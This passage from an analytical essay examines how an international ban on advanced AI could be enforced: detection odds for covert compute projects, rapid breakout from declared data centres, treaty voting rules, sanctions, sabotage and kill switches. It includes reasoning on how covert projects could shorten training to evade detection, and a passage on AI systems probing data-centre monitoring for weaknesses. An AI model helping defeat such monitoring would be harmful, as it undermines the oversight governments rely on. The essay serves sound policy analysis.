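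Governments also need time to respond. If they took three months to agree on a response and carry it out, they would have to find a six-month project in its first three months. At a rate of 0.5, that lowers their chance of finding it from 22% to 12%. For a three-year project, the chance falls only from 78% to 75%. There may also be more than one project. With three separate three-year projects, the chance of finding all of them before they end, ignoring response time, is 47%.

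A steady rate is a simplification, because a project is easiest to notice while it is buying chips, building and recruiting, and may be much harder to notice afterwards. A government that hoards chips before an agreement begins completes part of this early stage before any inspectors arrive.

Governments can use the same arithmetic to work out how much finding nothing should reassure them. Suppose they initially see a one-in-five chance that a rival has a covert project. After three years without a discovery, their estimate should fall to about 5% if the detection rate is 0.5 a year, but only to 14% if it is 0.14. Governments that don't know their detection rate can't tell which estimate to use.

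### Why the sources are partly dependent

The size of a project affects almost every way of finding it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller facilities employ fewer people and have a lower public profile, so they leave fewer traces in records and have fewer potential informants. They also use less electricity and need less cooling. A government can therefore make its project harder to detect through satellites, utility records and informants all at once by keeping it small.

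A member state's government may also control the electricity company, customs and the police, which would let it obstruct several sources of evidence at once. Analysts can share a mistaken assumption too, as they did about Iraq's electromagnets.

Some methods are also useful only alongside others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sensors for detecting underground construction may not be able to distinguish a data centre from any other tunnel. Analysts would need an informant or a purchase record to interpret the readings, so it would be wrong to count these sensors as an independent source with its own 30% chance.

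To illustrate partial dependence, suppose half of all covert projects are careless and half are careful. Each of the five sources has a 50% chance of exposing a careless project in a year and a 10% chance of exposing a careful one, so each source still averages 30%. Together, they would find 97% of the careless projects but only 41% of the careful ones, for an average of 69%. The 41% probably matters more, since a government able to build dangerous AI in secret is also likely to be good at keeping secrets.

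Dependence between detection methods sometimes helps the authorities. An engineer who defects with a list of sites can tell satellite analysts where to look and inspectors whom to interview. The chance of finding more evidence should rise sharply after the first good piece.

### Published judgements

The AI Futures Project expects a covert project to be slow because it would have few chips. In one branch of its scenario, 500,000 H100e are hidden out of about 200 million worldwide in 2029, and lawful AI research has roughly 200 times as many chips as the covert project. One reader calculated that the covert project in this branch would reach superintelligence in about 2044, whereas companies racing without a deal would have reached it in 2031. The reader asked why a year's work should take more than ten years. An author replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and the covert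 project has very little of it.

The size of the effect depends on how strongly progress responds to computing power. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing power would make an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress by AI systems that improve AI) about five times faster. If the same rule applied in reverse, a project with 200 times less computing power than its rivals would take about 40 years to make the progress they make in one year. The scenario's covert project does better than this, and leaked algorithms are an obvious possible reason.

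Astral Codex Ten reports a similar estimate from the AI Futures Project that assumes more hidden chips. By this estimate, if 1.5% of the world's computing power went into a covert military project, an intelligence explosion would still be more than a decade away. This is one reason Plan A aims to finish its work within a decade or two instead of halting AI indefinitely.

Chinese AI companies offer some evidence that a project with few chips can keep up better than such calculations imply. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models about six and a half months behind the best American ones, even though the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power. Under the rule that ten times the computing power makes progress five times faster, American progress should be about seven times faster than China's, and the gap should widen by more than ten months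 each year.

The gap has probably stayed small because following is easier than leading. Chinese companies can use published research and learn from other companies' models, and 80,000 Hours argues that they could not have kept up without American help. A covert project would have less access to such help and a much larger disadvantage in chips, but it could still follow the one project permitted under the ban.

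The only published probability comes from a Plan A co-author, who estimates about a 20% chance that a covert project either overtakes the companies taking part in the deal or gets close enough to force them to speed up. The same author worries more about the deal itself, citing a colleague's estimate that it has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years.

The 20% is the author's overall judgement, and it includes the chance that nobody tries. The author thinks the likelihood of either the United States or China attempting a significant covert project may be low. If the chance of an attempt were 40%, a total risk of 20% would mean that half of such attempts succeeded, which would not suggest much confidence in detection. The AI Futures Project sounds more confident when it says that the authorities would very likely find a project with 500,000 H100e, but that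 claim covers only one project in one branch of the scenario. A larger project might overtake the deal before anyone found it.

MIRI is more optimistic, though it gives no probability. One of its researchers expects the authorities to find the vast majority of existing chips and practically all new ones. The researcher thinks some chips and research would go undetected, but probably too little for a serious attempt at superintelligence, and adds that this is hard to predict.

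MIRI's optimism depends heavily on what governments believe. The researcher argues that leaders who thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone would spend billions of dollars on better verification, accept much more intrusive inspections and threaten severe penalties. Such leaders would also have little reason to start a covert project. This argument is reasonable for governments that share MIRI's view, but a covert project is most likely to come from one that doesn't. At the top of the researcher's range, 500,000 H100e could repeat one of today's largest training runs in two months. In that case, MIRI would be relying on its research ban and on informants to keep the project from getting much further.

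A covert project can catch up more easily under a complete halt, when the frontier isn't advancing. One of Plan A's authors thinks a project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A. If governments instead dismantled the chip industry, the author can imagine such a project making its algorithms 10 or 100 times more efficient between 2030 and 2040, which might leave it only a few years from fully automating AI research.

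### What could make a covert project faster

A covert project that starts with more knowledge has less left to do. Plan A assumes that its deal begins about a year before AI can take over the work of human programmers at the leading companies. One of its authors says that covert projects would look far more worrying if the deal began after that point. OpenAI's agents improved quickly at research tasks during 2026, so governments that want a deal in place before then may not have long to act.

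A covert project could skip most of its training, its largest single task, by stealing model weights. Suppose it obtains a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP and needs only another 10²⁵ FLOP of training to get the abilities it wants. With 10,000 H100e, the training time falls from eight years to 29 days. At a detection rate of 0.5 a year, the authorities' chance of finding the project during training falls from 98% to 4%. They might notice the theft, however, and that could be the best warning they get.

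Leaked algorithms shorten the project more gradually. If they tripled what it could do with each operation every year, a job that takes 10,000 H100e 290 days now would take 97 days if started in a year and 32 days if started in two. A project might even finish sooner by waiting. If it would need eight years for the equivalent of a 10²⁷ FLOP run starting immediately, it could instead wait two years for better algorithms and then do the job in less than 11 months. It would finish in under three years, with the chips switched off and almost undetectable for most of that time. Assuming a constant detection rate would overstate the authorities' chances of catching such a project.

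Koopmanschap and Barten call the point at which a control stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They expect the search for hidden sites to stop working before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of declared sites does. As the computing needed for a dangerous model falls, sites can shrink, so a covert project would need less time and be less likely to be detected unless inspectors improved as well.

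AI that speeds up research would reduce the chance of catching a project in time the most. At a detection rate of 0.5 a year, doubling the speed of a three-year project would cut that chance from 78% to 53%, and making it five times faster would cut it to 26%. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* discusses how automated research could produce extremely powerful systems after only a few months, and describes it as at least plausible that companies would want to do this in secret.

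The essay also lists common objections to the idea that such an effort could stay secret. Leaks become more likely as more people know and as the achievement becomes more important. Foreign intelligence agencies, especially China's, would probably find out. Developers might also need to serve the latest model to many customers to train it well. These are good reasons to doubt that a large company could hide an intelligence explosion for years, but they apply less to a small team that works for a few months and leaves most of the research to AI.

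Inspectors would also have AI, which could compare millions of customs records with satellite images much faster than human analysts can. But a new detection method only helps if it is in use before the covert project finishes, and a fast project might finish before governments agree on how to use the method.

### Rapid breakout from declared sites

The longest project times assume that a violator has only hidden chips. Davidson is more worried about the enormous stock of declared chips that Plan A would create, which he compares to filling a city with "dry tinder" while a fire is held outside the gates. The plan limits progress in algorithms from about 2030 but lets companies keep building data centres. He estimates that the world's AI computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

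Using the AI Futures Project's own rule, Davidson calculates that an intelligence explosion would happen 25 times faster in 2033 than at the start of the pause, and about 600 times faster in 2040:

- 100 times the computing power: 5 × 5 = 25 times faster
- 10,000 times the computing power: 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times faster

If the explosion would originally have taken a year, it would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A violator could speed it up further with banned algorithms, because Plan A would require companies to publish their research even when nobody was allowed to use the results.

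Detection within several days could then be too slow. The explosion might already be over, or the violator might have copied the improved weights and algorithms elsewhere before anyone shut down the data centres. In the simple model of a steady detection rate, a 90% chance of catching a two-week breakout requires an average detection time of about six days, while the same chance of catching a 15-hour breakout requires about six hours. Informants and satellites can't work that quickly, so detection would depend almost entirely on automatic monitoring inside the data centres.

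The violator would also attack that monitoring. Davidson thinks it would be very difficult to make the monitoring reliable against an opponent with millions of expert-level AI systems searching for weaknesses. He proposes that AI systems worldwide refuse to help with such searches, but acknowledges that people trying to strengthen the monitoring need to study the same weaknesses.

The calculation may overstate how fast a breakout could be, because it extends a rough rule across a 10,000-fold increase in computing power. More chips let researchers run more experiments side by side, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and each takes time to run. Even so, a breakout ten times slower than Davidson's 2040 estimate would take only six days.

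Plan A acknowledges the problem. It favours building more chips over improving algorithms because inspectors can monitor chips, whereas algorithms leak to covert projects. It relies on each side's ability to destroy the other's data centres to deter a breakout. One author notes that monitoring must become more accurate as the stock of chips grows. To rule out the misuse of 500,000 H100e, monitors could miss at most 0.25% of a world total of 200 million, but only 0.0025% after hundredfold growth.

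Davidson leans towards the opposite approach, in which governments stop the construction of new chip factories and data centres and let algorithms improve slowly. This would make a breakout slower but help covert projects, because improved algorithms are more likely to reach them. He suggests favouring algorithms that work well only with huge numbers of chips, or only on the hardware that lawful developers use. He isn't sure which approach is safer, but argues that it would be easier to start building data centres later than to persuade countries to destroy existing ones.

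An international project would have a smaller version of the same problem. If a host government secretly took control of the schedule at a project with two million chips, it could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 15 days. Under MIRI's halt, a declared site with 100,000 H100e would need 29 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which should give resident inspectors time to notice. Limiting the size of each site and the speed of connections between sites would give inspectors more time under any of these plans.

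### Running a shadow project

Under a halt, international authorities would gradually lose track of what a covert project could do. After ten years, they might not know how dangerous 50,000 hidden chips were. They could respond by running a "shadow" project, which would try to develop more advanced AI under close supervision, using only as many chips as they think a covert project has. If the shadow project took eight years to reach a dangerous level, governments would have some idea of how quickly their inspectors had to work.

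The MIRI researcher who discusses this idea has mixed feelings about it. To the researcher, it sometimes seems like the routine practice of paying friendly hackers to break into a company's computers, and sometimes like saying that "the good guys should chase a ghost off of a cliff". The researcher argues that if international supervision were enough to make this work safe, there would be no need for a halt. MIRI leaves the decision to the negotiators.

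A shadow project could also be misleading. The authorities would have to guess how many chips to give it, how talented the covert team was and what that team had stolen. The MIRI researcher's own guess about the number of chips spans a factor of 50. If the shadow team failed to find an important algorithm, that would be weak evidence that nobody else had found it, and any such algorithm it did find would be a prime target for spies.

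The case for a shadow project is stronger where an international project is already developing AGI. Its researchers would know the best methods available, and testing how well those methods work on a small number of chips would add little risk to what the project was already taking. Setting aside 10,000 chips would use 0.5% of the capacity of a project with two million. The team could stop well short of a dangerous model and extrapolate from smaller runs. The results would need to be among the international project's most closely guarded secrets.

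Governments could measure how long detection takes without training any advanced AI. A trusted team could hide a cluster that ran harmless calculations, and the authorities could time how long inspectors took to find it. Repeating this with sites of different sizes would replace some of the guesses about detection rates with data. The team would probably be less determined and less ruthless than a government hiding a real project, so inspectors who failed to find the test cluster would have good reason to worry that they would miss a real one.

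## Responding to a suspected violation

Inspectors will rarely have proof when they first suspect a covert project. They may have only an unusual electricity reading or a tip from someone who could be lying. Governments then have to decide whether the evidence justifies an inspection, a penalty or an attack, and one of those governments may be the accused.

### From a tip to a formal accusation

Under MIRI's draft treaty, evidence would go to an Information Consolidation division inside the treaty's technical body. The treaty would not require governments to spy, but Scher and colleagues expect them to do so anyway for their own security. They cite the IAEA as a precedent because it demanded a special inspection in North Korea after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium.

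Intelligence services usually share information on condition that the recipient does not pass it on without permission. Scher and colleagues mention this rule as a model, but their draft conflicts with it by requiring the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. If Japan reported a suspicious site in China, China would find out what Japan knew. Japan could protect its source by using the tip to find evidence it can show openly. For example, if an informant supplied the site's address, Japan might find a commercial satellite image of the site and submit only the image.

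A government that suspected a violation would notify the accused, the head of the technical body and the Executive Council. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation was unconvincing and the council ordered an inspection at once, the host would have another 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In those six days, a site with 100,000 H100e could complete about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times MIRI's ceiling for a new model. An accuser with strong evidence would do better to request an inspection immediately, which the draft also permits.

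The draft treaty does not say how much proof an accused government must give to clear itself, and some accusations are much easier to answer than others. A government accused of losing chips can produce them, or the destruction certificates that the treaty requires for discarded ones, but a government accused of hiding a team of theorists has no comparable evidence to offer.

### Who decides

Under Forethought's treaty, members would settle the matter by weighted vote. Enforcement and rulings on whether a non-member is in good standing both count as major decisions, which require two-thirds of the votes. The United States would hold 52%, so it could block any penalty but apparently couldn't impose one alone. The other eight founders would hold 15% between them, bringing the founders' total to 67%, barely over two-thirds. If one of those eight with an average share dissented, the motion would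 need later members' support to pass.

However, the United States might be able to act alone. Forethought reserves 23% of the shares for later investors, including companies, which can't vote. If those shares weren't counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. Forethought's summary guards against this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine), but the draft treaty omits that condition.

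| | Forethought's treaty | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Member countries, by share of investment | The United States and China, at first |
| Needed for a penalty | Two-thirds of the votes | Both must agree |
| If the suspect is a small member | The United States and all other founders are just enough | Both must agree |
| If the suspect is China | Possible | China can block it |
| If the suspect is the United States | Impossible, since the rest hold 48% | The United States can block it |
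| What others can do without a vote | Use the kill switches | Take "Protective Actions" alone |

Neither system can convict the United States, and MIRI's can't convict China either. If a council of two barred the suspect from voting, the accuser would be the only judge. A larger council or an independent panel would be fairer, but the United States and China might refuse to join a treaty that let others convict them. An appeal to the UN Security Council would not help, since both countries have a veto there.

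The options in the last row of the table also have limits. Forethought's kill switches would stop the international project's data centres, but not a secret American site without one. MIRI's Protective Actions could be used against a secret site, but they include sabotage and military force.

### From sanctions to force

Both plans start with mild responses.

| Response | What the violator loses | Main weakness |
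|---|---|---|
| Explanation and inspection | Some secrecy | Warns the violator |
| Extra monitoring or surrender of hardware | Declared chips | Misses hidden chips |
| No new chips | Growth and replacements | Existing chips keep running |
| Exclusion from AI trade and benefits | Access to models, a share of profits | Weak against a country with good AI of its own |
| Wider sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans | Trade and travel | May take years |
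| Sabotage | Time and equipment | The violator can rebuild |
| Force | Buildings and hardware | Could start a war, and copies of the weights may survive |

The mild responses are usually slow. Cutting off new chips, for instance, might reduce a covert project's computing power by less than a tenth in the first year. Excluding a country from the international project's benefits could work faster if its government fears that project. Under Forethought's plan, a country that lost its good standing would also lose the project's commitment not to use AI to violate its sovereignty, which may worry its government more than the lost trade.

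Under MIRI's draft, members are expected to try sanctions and diplomacy before Protective Actions, except in emergencies. Scher and colleagues give Iran as a precedent for going further. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly developed by the United States and Israel, destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010 but did not end the nuclear programme, and the two countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Repeated delays may be good enough with centrifuges, but they are much less useful against software that the violator can copy and restart elsewhere.

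A single member could take Protective Actions if it had "credible evidence", a phrase the draft does not define. It would have to publish its reasons, name its targets and say what would make it stop. It could not use these actions to take territory or change a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

These rules would make it harder to sustain a pretext for an attack, but they would not prevent one. Bombing a rival's data centres would damage its economy and armed forces even if the centres contained no forbidden project. The Executive Council would review each action afterwards, but the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The false claims about Iraqi laboratories in 2003 show that an invented accusation can last a long time when powerful people want to believe it.

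### The threat of sabotage

Scher and colleagues discuss force openly because they think the threat of it is central to getting countries to comply. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a concept from 2025, relies on a similar threat without a treaty. A state might decide against trying to dominate the world through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, perhaps by quietly spoiling a training run or, in the extreme, by bombing a data centre.

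In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the risk of war as high in a world where countries deter one another's AI development by threatening sabotage. Deterrence would be stable only if rivals could see one another's progress and interfere with it. AI companies would need security that kept out terrorists but still let in foreign spies. A covert project hides its progress from rivals, so the threat of sabotage is only as effective as the system for detecting violations.

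Governments must also understand the threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM works only if the main governments already believe in it. A leader who thinks AI is an ordinary industry will not expect an air strike over a training run, and may treat one as unprovoked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think such a regime would probably be temporary, because hardware and algorithms keep improving. But they note that an unrestrained race raises the risk of escalation too.

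*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that the United States and China would probably not go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. It suggests this could change if the rival's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, and compares the risk a government might then accept with the one the United States took in the Cuban missile crisis. This is a serious problem for deterrence, because an attack would do the most good early, when the evidence is weak and a threat to attack is hardest to believe. An attack may come too late if a government waits until the danger is obvious.

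### Data centres within a rival's reach

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes two models of enforcement. One relies on sanctions and the Security Council, as most treaties do. In the other, countries hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can stop AI development by withholding its key.

Plan A uses the second model. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and its chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China. China's data centres would be in Canada and need similar messages from the United States. If either side broke the deal, the other could stop the messages and destroy the buildings, so Mongolia and Canada would have to accept being targets. Putting the data centres in third countries is meant to let each side respond "bloodlessly", without starting a world war, according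 to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Plan A's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo.

Tom Davidson of Forethought doubts that the threat would work. A breakout would be hard to detect in time, and a violator might secretly disable the shutdown mechanism or fly in troops to defend the buildings. He suggests banning each country's armed forces from the area around its own data centres. If Europe were a third AI power and only China could reach some of its data centres, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

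Davidson worries most that the innocent side would not carry out the threat. The fear of retaliation that stops countries from launching nuclear attacks would here stop them from punishing a violation, because a country that destroyed the violator's data centres would expect to lose its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, or the violator could quickly rebuild. Davidson thinks that by the late 2030s in Plan A's scenario, this would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

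China would have a particular reason to hesitate. Under Plan A, each country keeps some older chips in storage that the other side can't easily destroy. In 2040, China would have 20% of the world's computing power and the United States 35%, but China would have only 8% of the stored chips and the United States 80%. If both sides destroyed all the chips outside storage, China would go from more than half of America's computing power to a tenth of it.

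Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would make the threat believable, but it would leave nobody to question a false alarm. A system with a 1% chance of a false alarm each year would have about a 10% chance of at least one in a decade. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system for automating nuclear launch decisions as a precedent, and they consider such automation dangerous.

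Smaller penalties would be more credible. Suppose, for illustration, that a hidden chip is worth three declared ones to a violator who goes undetected, and that the chance of detection is 41%, as with the careful projects in the earlier example. The expected gain per hidden chip is 0.59 × 3, or about 1.8 declared chips. Taking away five declared chips for every hidden one found would make the expected loss about 2.1, which is more than the expected gain. But such a penalty would not deter a government that expected its covert project to make it unbeatable.

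### Countries outside the ban

A country that never joined the treaty can't violate it, but members can make it harder and less attractive for that country to build AGI. The MIRI team's answer to critics who worry about non-members is mainly to deny those countries chips. MIRI argues that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, no outside country could make state-of-the-art AI hardware. Members would also stop non-member countries from renting their chips and ban imports of AI services developed there.

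Denying China chips would be much less effective if it stayed outside the project, as it might under Forethought's plan, because it has its own chip factories and an established smuggling trade. Exclusion from AI trade would also hurt China less than it would hurt a country with no AI industry. Sabotaging its AI development would mean attacking a nuclear power that had never agreed to tolerate sabotage.

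Inducements may work better with smaller countries. MIRI would offer them computing power for permitted uses and technical help, and would cover part of the monitoring costs. Forethought would give countries in good standing a stake in the project, including 5% of the equity divided equally among them. If 190 countries qualified and the project was worth $10 trillion, each would own about $2.6 billion of it from that part alone. A poor country would have a lot to lose by violating the ban, but it probably wouldn't have built AGI anyway. Plan A would offer other countries similar benefits, although Astral Codex Ten calls this mostly "a nice gesture" because few of them could do much with AI on their own.

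MIRI's examples of pressure on outsiders had mixed results. Scher and colleagues concede that severe sanctions were not enough to stop North Korea from keeping its nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A failed penalty could also bring down the agreement. MIRI expects that some members might abandon the treaty and join the race if they weren't certain they could stop an outsider's project.

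MIRI's draft lets a member country withdraw with a year's notice, but the country must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters. A country that refused would be openly preparing to break the ban. Scher and colleagues say that parties worried about this could install mutual kill switches or move important equipment abroad, but their draft requires neither.

### Groups without a state

A terrorist organisation or a secretive company has no seat on a council and may have little trade to lose, so political penalties and trade sanctions may have little effect on it. If the local government cooperates, such measures are hardly needed, because the police can get a warrant, search the building and arrest the people inside. Courts also offer the accused better protection than a foreign government deciding alone whether its own evidence is credible.

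Chip denial should work best against groups that can't build chip factories or order customs officers to look away. MIRI also proposes threatening researchers with arrest if they move to a non-member country to do banned work. Koopmanschap and Barten expect more groups to be able to break an agreement as the computing needed for dangerous AI falls, which would make enforcement more expensive even if every known chip remained under control.

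The hardest case is a group in a country whose government can't or won't act. MIRI's draft allows Protective Actions against "a State or other actor", but an attack would hit the territory of a government that might not have known about the group. Offering that government evidence and police help first would be safer, unless its officials were likely to warn the suspects.

### Three clues and one building

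A hypothetical warehouse in a member state is registered as a cold store and draws a steady 15 MW. Shipping records show that servers with 10,000 H100e never reached their buyer and were last recorded at a nearby port. Then someone anonymously reports that the warehouse contains AI chips.

The analyst assumes that one candidate site in 1,000 is covert, as in the earlier search example, and that the clues are independent. For each clue, the analyst multiplies the odds that the site is covert by how many times more often the clue would appear at a covert site than at an innocent one. All the percentages are invented.

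| Clue | Appears at a covert site | Appears at an innocent site | Chance that this site is covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady power demand | 90% | 5% | 2% |
| Missing shipment nearby | 50% | 2% | 31% |
| Anonymous report | 20% | 1% | 90% |

The last number depends heavily on how reliable the informant is. Somebody who had read about the missing shipment might have guessed the rest, or a rival intelligence service might have written the report to get inspectors into the building. If such a report was only twice as likely to appear for a covert site as for an innocent one, the final chance would be 47% instead of 90%.

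An inspection is reasonable at either figure, and probably at 31%, because a mistake would disrupt the owner's business for only a day or two. But even at 90%, bombing the warehouse would carry a one-in-ten chance of destroying a building full of frozen food and killing the people who work there.

Waiting a week for inspectors also gives the project another week to train, which matters more the less computation it has left. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 H100e, a week is about 2% of the time needed. If the project had stolen a leading model and needed only another 10²⁵ FLOP, a week would be about a quarter of the time needed. The authorities would not know which was true, or when the run had started.

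Suppose that letting the project succeed would be 100 times as bad as bombing an innocent warehouse. At 90% confidence, attacking immediately would be better than waiting if the delay raised the project's chance of success by more than about 0.1 percentage points. At 47% confidence, the threshold would be about 1.1 percentage points. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would set the ratio far above 100 and could justify an attack on very weak evidence, which would horrify someone who doubts that superintelligence is so dangerous. The calculation also ignores retaliation, which could outweigh everything else if the attacked country had nuclear weapons.

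A better option than attacking or simply waiting is for the authorities to watch everyone who leaves the warehouse and ask the host to cut off its electricity while inspectors travel there. If the building turned out to be a cold store, the treaty's members could pay for the spoiled food. Generators might keep the chips running, but generating 15 MW would require regular fuel deliveries that observers could see.

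The host might refuse to let anyone in. If governments hiding a covert site refused 80% of the time, and innocent ones with other secrets to protect refused 20% of the time, a refusal would raise the 90% estimate to 97% and the 47% estimate to 78%. If the host was a small country, the members could then cut off its chip supplies and AI trade at once, and the argument for sabotage would be much stronger. If the warehouse was in China or the United States, the host could veto the inspection under MIRI's draft, and an attack would risk nuclear war. The other governments would probably keep watching the building and try to find an employee willing to talk.
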